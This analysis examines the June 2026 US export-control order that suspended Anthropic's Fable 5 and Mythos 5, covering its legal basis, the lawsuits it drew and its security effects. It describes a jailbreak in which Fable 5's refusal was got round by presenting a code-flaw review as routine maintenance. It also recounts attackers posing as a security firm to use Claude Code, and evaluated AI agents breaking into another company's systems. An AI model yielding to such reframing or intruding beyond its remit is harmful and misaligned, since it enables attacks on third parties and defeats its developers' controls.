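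An American control on a closed model would have lapsed once open models overtook it, but the Chinese limits on size and training would not lapse automatically. ERNIE 5.0 would stay restricted until the ministries took it off the list, even if anyone could download a better model. The spokesperson promised that the ministries would remove outdated technology, but officials would decide when.

The US rule would have exempted open models, while China's draft would license new ones automatically. Developers might hardly notice the difference for now, but automatic licensing would give the ministry advance notice of releases, which was also one purpose of the American encryption controls. Officials could also later stop granting the licenses. If they did, fewer strong open models would appear, and open models would probably fall further behind closed ones.

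Both countries exempt access to models partly because their export control systems treat an export as something that moves from one country to another. There is also a commercial reason, since foreign customers pay for access. Reuters notes that the exclusion could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad, and the Biden administration likewise wanted American AI to spread to friendly countries. Either government could still cut off access later if it changed its mind.

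These are good reasons, but both governments would still rely on developers to keep dangerous users out. Under the Chinese draft, a company would need a licence to export AI technology for finding software flaws, yet a foreign customer could use a restricted model to look for such flaws through its API. Rivals can also use access to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, which is known as distillation.

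The American government encountered this gap first. The warning officials received in June 2026 was about a jailbreak, which requires only an ordinary account. Even if BIS had been fully enforcing 4E091, the rule would not have addressed the problem.

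## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: what it required and on what legal basis

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, to try to stop foreigners from using a closed model over the internet. Neither the American rule on weights nor the Chinese draft would prevent that use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic offered to selected technology and security firms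 in April.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the Fable release several times and officials had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. No law required approval, but if officials gave it, their order three days after the release is harder to explain.

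### Two accounts of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

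On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model. A White House official said they checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had proof. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Officials told Politico that they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the weakness. By their account, Amodei joined three calls, argued that the bypass was narrow, and asked for more time and information, but never promised to take the model down. One official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, similarly claimed publicly that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that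 Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026).

A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Another told Politico that there was no begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blames the company's attitude, and a source close to the company who says it never refused to fix anything. Officials also say they heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false".

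The accounts overlap more than the quotations suggest, since both say that officials asked Anthropic to remove the model and that Amodei didn't agree. Ninety minutes from 1 p.m. would have ended at 2.30, and the letter came at 5.21, so there was time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. The complaint about missing details probably concerns the first call, since Amodei was soon arguing about what kind of jailbreak it was. It is unclear whether officials ever gave Anthropic a realistic chance to repair Fable 5 while keeping it online.

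The government's concern is also unclear. Commerce gave no specific details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials mostly talked about the jailbreak, but *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that one said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. The reason mattered to how the order might end, because a company can fix a jailbreak but can do little about the government's defences.

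### Why everyone lost access

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sending either model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

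The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic left its other models running.

Checking people at login would not have been enough, because many businesses connect their own software to a model through the API. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that a foreign employee or contractor might reach Fable 5 through such a tool. If an American company's sales software forwards requests from staff in Toronto, Anthropic may see only the American customer. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, presumably to comply.

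Licences were also unlikely to allow a quick return. One of the provisions that Commerce cited requires officials to review applications with "a presumption of denial" (BIS, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*).

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn for everyone and knew the order would have that effect. The article can't prove what officials knew, but the officials' own account of the calls supports the claim about what they wanted. They had asked Anthropic to take the model down, and nobody on either side describes them asking it to screen out foreigners.

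The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff. Citizens and green-card holders could keep working with the models, but employees on work visas and foreign nationals in its offices abroad could not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, the control would make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

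Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mayer Brown notes that the letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. On paper, Anthropic's foreign employees therefore still needed a licence to use Fable 5, even though it was the version with more safeguards.

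Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### The two powers in the letter

Lawyers could not see which powers Commerce had used until Bloomberg published the June letter on 16 June. It was an is-informed letter that covered every foreign national in the world. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce fairly often sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but those letters concern particular counterparties.

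The first power comes from section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. An export-control expert quoted by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used this power before.

The difficulty is which technologies the section covers. In the text at FindLaw, its controls, including interim ones imposed by notice to a single company, apply to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", a step that involves several agencies and public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed this process before controlling the models and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. The plainer reading is that officials first identify a technology and may then control it quickly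 while they write a permanent rule, though Commerce could answer that an interim control would be of little use if it had to wait for public comment.

The second power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach certain countries' military intelligence agencies, such as Russia's GRU. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus those under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

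The order covers people with no apparent link to foreign military intelligence, such as a Canadian developer of legal software. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could reply that a wide control on an online service is justified because an intelligence officer can open an account under a false name from almost anywhere. Even so, it is hard to read "specific exports" as covering every export to everyone abroad. The report about a China-linked group, if true, would fit this provision much better than Amazon's jailbreak does.

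### Is a model "technology"?

Both powers depend on the models being something that BIS can control. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Blueprints for a missile engine fit this definition easily, but a frontier model is harder to classify because someone has to identify the item it is information for. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce named no such item in its letter. The regulatory definition does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI.

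Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, identifies three things that Commerce might have meant to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit the rules best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's computers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff but not ordinary customers. The second is the model's answers. If Fable 5 writes instructions for building a cyber weapon that is itself on the control list, those instructions are arguably information needed to develop the weapon. The third and broadest is any use of the running model, which is how Anthropic understood the order.

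Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument about answers ingenious but doubts that it can support this order. An answer clearly passes to the user, so something has crossed the border. But Commerce placed its requirement on the two models, and it didn't mention particular answers or name a weapon they would help to build. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model also has nothing to do with weapons.

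BIS couldn't easily have relied on the control list instead, because the unenforced entry 4E091 covered weights and not access.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if a model counts as technology, Commerce still has to show that Anthropic "sent" Fable 5 to Canada when a Canadian uses it in Toronto, or "released" it to her when she uses it while studying in Ohio. She never sees the weights or the source code in either place.

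BIS had told companies for years that this kind of service was not an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that firms renting out computing power ship nothing to the customer merely by providing it. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), BIS also said the provider was not the exporter of data that customers chose to send, and it built on this reasoning in a January 2011 opinion about deemed exports. The third opinion, from 2014, comes closest to Fable 5. A company had asked about customers who used fully featured software in the cloud without downloading it, and BIS again treated remote use as outside its rules.

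A 2016 BIS rule defining "release" also helps Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology doesn't reveal it. A person who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet learns very little about how the model works.

Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. If a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, access may transfer some of the technology even though the weights stay where they are. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of difficult, uncertain copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to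 see why it should make access to a model one.

The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be far cheaper than training a comparable model from scratch, and because BIS wrote its cloud opinions before anyone sold access to systems like these. An agency can also change how it interprets its own rules. But BIS had not withdrawn the three opinions or explained why they no longer applied, and companies had relied on them for more than a decade.

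Harvard Law Review also mentions an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. It would be awkward for Anthropic to claim this exception while also arguing that customers never receive the model, but the exception makes more sense as a fallback. If access does count as a release, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public three days before the letter arrived.

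### The bill in the Senate

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as controlling remote access to items under ECRA. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill would let Commerce extend existing controls to remote use when that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

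The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls currently "do not apply to remote access of items". This is awkward for Commerce, which acted five months later as though they did. The Senate received the bill on 13 January and sent it to the banking committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed that referral as the latest action in June, so Commerce couldn't rely on the bill when it wrote to Anthropic.

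A court would probably give the bill limited weight. Only one chamber had passed it, and members sometimes vote for a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Lawler was also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent access to restricted technology. Even if the bill had been law, it would have settled only whether Commerce can control access, and the department would still have needed a valid control on the models themselves.

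### The government's best case

Officials believed on Friday morning that a newly released model could help hostile states or criminals break into American computers. Issuing an ordinary rule takes months, and Congress had passed no law that let anyone block an unsafe model. The Commerce Department already had a legal power that let it act within hours, without publishing the weakness for others to exploit. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but does not say this of the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

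An order under this power is also easy to reverse, and Commerce reversed this one in 18 days. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, wants clearer rules but also argues for acting early, because a government can't take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

The government would have had an advantage in court. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and ECRA exempts export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would have had to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Bernstein shows that such challenges can succeed, but the first ruling that the encryption rules were unconstitutional came nearly two years after that suit was filed. Anthropic, which had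 a new product offline and planned to go public, negotiated instead.

The need for speed is a strong reason for the first few days of the order but a weaker one for the rest, because by the second week officials had had time to publish a standard, limit the order to particular countries or tell Anthropic what would end it. The four House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access and who would decide. They wanted a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax the order.

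### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers, the American legal software start-up Legion LegalTech, sued the United States on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had been building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, and some of its developers worked from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Canadian developers mattered to the case because they would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to restore it for Americans.

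The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked the judge to cancel the order and had signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, that no entry on the control list covered access to a cloud-hosted model, and that the order had cut Legion off from a product it had a contractual right to use.

Legion also invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind American sanctions. Congress barred the government from using this law to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall into that category. This is close to Bernstein's free-speech argument, except that a customer is making it instead of the author. Without that limit, the law might look like a better basis for cutting off access, because the Treasury already uses sanctions to stop companies providing some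 cloud services to Russia.

No judge ruled on the order, because Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Bernstein's case also ended without a lasting appeal ruling after the government had changed its rules. A short-lived order is particularly hard to test in court, since the government can withdraw it before a judge decides and then issue another.

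### Licensing in effect

Transformer argues that the government had in practice created a licensing regime by showing that it would force a model off the market if it thought the model too dangerous. Anthropic and many safety advocates had long wanted the government to have some power of this kind, but Transformer calls the resulting regime "the worst version of one". Officials acted after the release, on a report from another company, with no agreed threshold for danger. They were already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

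The order bound only Anthropic, so it was not strictly a licensing regime, and other developers could still release models without asking anyone. The White House had promised voluntary testing and no compulsory licences in an executive order ten days earlier. But an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Other developers would have to take that seriously despite the executive order, because they had just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight.

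Hoefer, who works in government relations in Washington, is more interested in how several such decisions become precedents that together begin to work like a rule nobody has debated or written down. He thinks officials have to choose between two theories. They could restrict a model only if it adds to what an attacker can already get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is, which could cover nearly every frontier model. The second is far easier to administer because officials needn't know what every other model can do, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it.

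The June order could rest on either theory, because Commerce never explained publicly which one it was using. Lifting the order did not settle the legal question either. When Commerce lifted it, the three old opinions that remote access needs no licence were still on the BIS website. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shut down two models because Commerce had told it that remote access did need one.

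## Whether the June 2026 order reduced the danger

Even if the Commerce Department lacked the power to issue the June order, the order could have made people safer. For 18 days, no member of the public could use Fable 5 to break into computer systems. How much this helped depends on what attackers could do with the models they still had, and officials and security experts disagreed about that.

### Two standards of risk

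Whether the order made sense as a safety measure depends partly on which standard officials apply. Hoefer describes two: restricting any model with a dangerous ability, or restricting only a model that gives adversaries something new.

The best argument for considering only the danger a model adds is that other controls deny criminals so little. If a criminal can get the same help from a competing model, withdrawing the first one delays the criminal by an afternoon, while the developer and all its honest customers bear the full burden.

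The best argument for restricting any dangerous ability is that nobody can withdraw it once it has spread. The clearest proof that a model adds something new would be an attack that used the model. Hoefer also doubts that the agencies know enough about rival models to apply the narrower standard.

A developer can switch off a hosted model, but it can't take back the flaws users have already found with it or the attack code they have saved. That seems a better reason to test a model carefully before release than to withdraw it three days later.

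In June, officials appear to have used the narrower standard. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. Under the broader standard, the government would have had trouble explaining why it left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. Both sides were therefore arguing about added danger, but Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 with what other models would produce, while officials seem to have compared everything the model could do without its safeguards with what its rivals could do.

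### What Amazon's researchers found

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by its founder, Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed outside description of Amazon's paper. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and created the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report security flaws.

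By her account, the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

Fable 5 had refused a request and the researchers found a way around the refusal, so Moussouris is too generous to Anthropic in arguing that this was defensive work and that they had not bypassed anything. Anthropic itself calls the method a bypass, and says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code, called a "proof of concept", to understand a flaw and check a repair, but an attacker can use it as a blueprint. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said this ability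 was what had alarmed the White House, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

The seriousness of the bypass depends on what it gave access to. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies Amazon's finding as minor.

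Officials had a good reason to worry about a universal jailbreak. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) points out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so a universal jailbreak would have given every Fable 5 customer the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. Anthropic said that its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding one, but that somebody probably would eventually. Amazon had reported a smaller flaw within about two days of the release, and a cautious official could reasonably have wondered what others would find in the next two weeks.

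### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's results. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried could write the proof of concept, and the eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

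Anthropic had much to gain from this result, and it did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the rule it used to decide that two answers matched. Some of the flaws were already public, so they might have been in a model's training data. The test covered only the code in Amazon's paper, so it can't show what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same method on harder code with unknown flaws. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the result, because Amazon and the government both had the findings and could easily have checked the claim.

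Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to defend, compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's earlier model, Mythos Preview. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

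The gap was wider in later tests, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. A second simulation gives firmer evidence of a lead, because the newer Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and no model had completed it before.

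AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them, so the results don't show how either model would do against a company watching for intruders. They also don't cover Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But they partly support the officials' claim about a bar, since Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 on the longest attacks and Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

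The tests therefore partly support both sides. Other models could probably have produced the results Amazon obtained, but Fable 5's safeguards were also blocking abilities that other models probably lacked.

### How severe the jailbreak was

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria are how much ability the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could learn it. Anthropic did not publish a score for Amazon's finding, but the public evidence is enough to attempt one.

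The finding scores low on added ability because weaker models could reproduce it. An official could rate it somewhat higher because nobody had published a test on harder code. But Stamos said that Fable 5 could not search all of Linux, a very large operating system, for security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim it could.

Breadth is harder to score, but a middle score would be fair. The researchers got help with one kind of task, which suggests a low score. Under Anthropic's wording, however, a method that works on "multiple different targets" scores high. This method worked on several flaws in different pieces of code, and it might have worked on much of the code users could paste in.

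The effort needed to mount an attack suggests a low score. Moussouris describes several manual steps, and a proof of concept still needs further work to become a working attack. Stamos said that only the two Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. But the first step was an ordinary request that needed no special skill, so an official could again give a middle score.

An official would have the best case for a high score on the fourth criterion, how easily someone could learn the method. The researchers found the method quickly, and it required no secret knowledge. Anthropic then described it publicly in its statement on the night of the order.

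Overall, this was probably a low-severity jailbreak, even though it was easy to find, because attackers can get what it provides elsewhere. But the low score depends heavily on the first criterion, which is based on the narrower standard of risk. An official who wanted to restrict any dangerous ability would reject that criterion and reach a different score.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Moussouris had wrongly predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but she was right that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The gain in safety may be very small, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could already do everything Amazon had reported.

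### The government's need for time

Officials also wanted time to strengthen their own systems before attackers had a model as good as Mythos. On 13 May, a letter released by Rep. Latta's office (2026) had already warned the national cyber director that AI could find and exploit software flaws at a scale that existing public and private processes could not handle. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly describes "a limited window" to prepare.

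A delay only helps if defenders use the time to fix flaws, which can be slow. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that by late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them, about 6%. A delay of 18 days would not have cleared much of that backlog. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, 18 days is about an eighth of one doubling.

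The order also worked against its own purpose by taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were supposed to use the delay. The House letter had instead asked for trusted defenders to have wider access to such models. The government might have gained more time for repairs by suspending Fable 5 and leaving Mythos 5 with its vetted users. Two weeks later, it reached roughly that position for American organisations.

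### The suspected Chinese access

The other concern was the single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, retells this as a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, which the original report does not say.

Two days later, the White House told Axios about what may be the same case. It said Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that officials had threatened export controls as a result. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat.

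Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024. The worry seems to have been about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. SK Telecom denied having ties to China.

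If officials had evidence of a leak to Beijing, that would be a much better reason for urgent action than the jailbreak was. A hostile government could use Mythos to find flaws that nobody else knew about, or train its own model on Mythos's answers. But the public evidence is thin, and Anthropic had already withdrawn SK Telecom's access before the order. Commerce could have used an is-informed letter to require a licence for particular Mythos customers, which would have dealt with a doubtful partner without affecting Fable 5.

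The earlier dispute may still help explain why officials reacted so strongly to Amazon's warning. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report that the administration had been considering export controls on Anthropic's models for several weeks. Officials who already thought Anthropic was careless about who used Mythos had less reason to accept its assurances about a jailbreak.

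### What defenders lost

Defense One (2026) reported that Stamos organised an open letter, published on a website called "Free Fable", asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June. Two days later nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security staff and executives from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

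CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories argued Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The signatories know what defenders need, so their view of the harm to defenders deserves weight. They are a weaker source on the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed before reading Amazon's paper. Their claim that the models are not uniquely good also seems to conflict with what Anthropic says about Mythos 5.

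The loss of Fable 5 itself probably mattered less to security teams than the letter implies. The letter jokingly described the model's safeguards as so strict that they became "a source of humor" on launch day, and users complained that the model refused basic defensive work. Anthropic was already passing many of those requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Security teams lost a strong general programming assistant, but not a specialised tool for finding flaws.

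Mythos 5 was a greater loss for the few organisations that had it. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic, and Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found with the model in a single release. Krikorian admits that most of the flaws such models find are not working exploits. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so the 271 bugs show how useful such a model can be to defenders but do not measure what they lost under the order. Some of Anthropic's partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Commerce lifted the order.

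The order may have a longer-lasting effect on what companies build. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. Moussouris has seen a badly drafted control do similar damage. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries, added "intrusion software" to its lists in language so broad that it covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She spent years in the American group that renegotiated the text to exempt them. Anthropic's new classifier, which refuses more requests for ordinary debugging, is an early example of this kind of damage in AI.

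A rule against foreign nationals also shuts out some of a laboratory's own researchers, though it is unclear how many. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of a laboratory's engineers out of its models. That doesn't follow, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or hold green cards. The share shut out is probably well below 70%, but could still be large enough to disrupt a research team.

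### Foreign customers and Chinese models

Foreign politicians reacted quickly. Nolan quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who called the order a "wake-up call", and reports that former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Many of these politicians already wanted their countries to depend less on American technology, but the order gave them a much better example.

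Competitors also used the order. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also count that as a response. Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, so the order affected at most the timing or promotion of the release.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order denied China very little and that European and Asian customers are now looking for steadier suppliers. He notes that one attraction of open models is that no country can suddenly ban their use. A shift by customers is plausible, especially as the best open models are only months behind, but Lewis gives no figures for customers who have switched.

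Graylin and Rosenwasser cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The order can't have caused most of this increase, because the increase began about a year and a half before June 2026 and the order lasted only 18 days.

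The figure is also limited evidence about the wider market, because it measures the text that models process, not what customers pay, and leaves out everyone who buys directly from a developer. Finding an effect of the order would require comparing OpenRouter's figures for the weeks just before and after 12 June with the trend, but Graylin and Rosenwasser don't give those figures. Even with them, an effect would be hard to identify, because Chinese companies released two strong models at about the same time.

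Statements by politicians and competitors therefore show that trust was damaged, but there is no good evidence yet of how much this has affected sales. The effect may also be slow to appear. A hospital that has built its systems around an American model won't replace it in a fortnight, but it might ask for a second supplier when its contract comes up for renewal.

### What a nationality rule cannot reach

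Any protection the order gave against domestic criminals was accidental. American attackers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship. If it had been able to do so on 12 June, Americans could have kept using the model, with the same jailbreak, while the government restricted everyone else.

Better checks might not stop the most dangerous foreign users. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). Anthropic estimated that the tool did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests.

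Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products. A group that can pose as a security firm can probably also borrow an American identity or work through an American company's account. A licence rule would make this harder and legally riskier, which might deter careless users. It would do less against an intelligence agency, and it would exclude millions of ordinary foreign customers who have no reason to lie about where they come from. Similarly, Moussouris wrote after access returned that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese AI developers, who have been training their models partly on American ones, but had not slowed them down.

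Monitoring how people use a model would catch some of the users whom a nationality check misses. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks and investigate jailbreaks, which works the same way for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. Monitoring examines the behaviour that causes the harm, though imperfectly, because offensive and defensive requests can look identical.

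Rules about customers don't address AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, according to an investigation by METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models. Checking customers' nationality would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was testing its own agents.

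## Voluntary review backed by the threat of controls: June to December 2026

A rule based on customers' nationality doesn't stop American attackers, and it takes effect only once a model is on sale. Testing a model before release avoids both problems. On 2 June 2026, President Trump asked for voluntary tests of this kind. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer.

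### Executive Order 14409

Trump set out the plan in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers.

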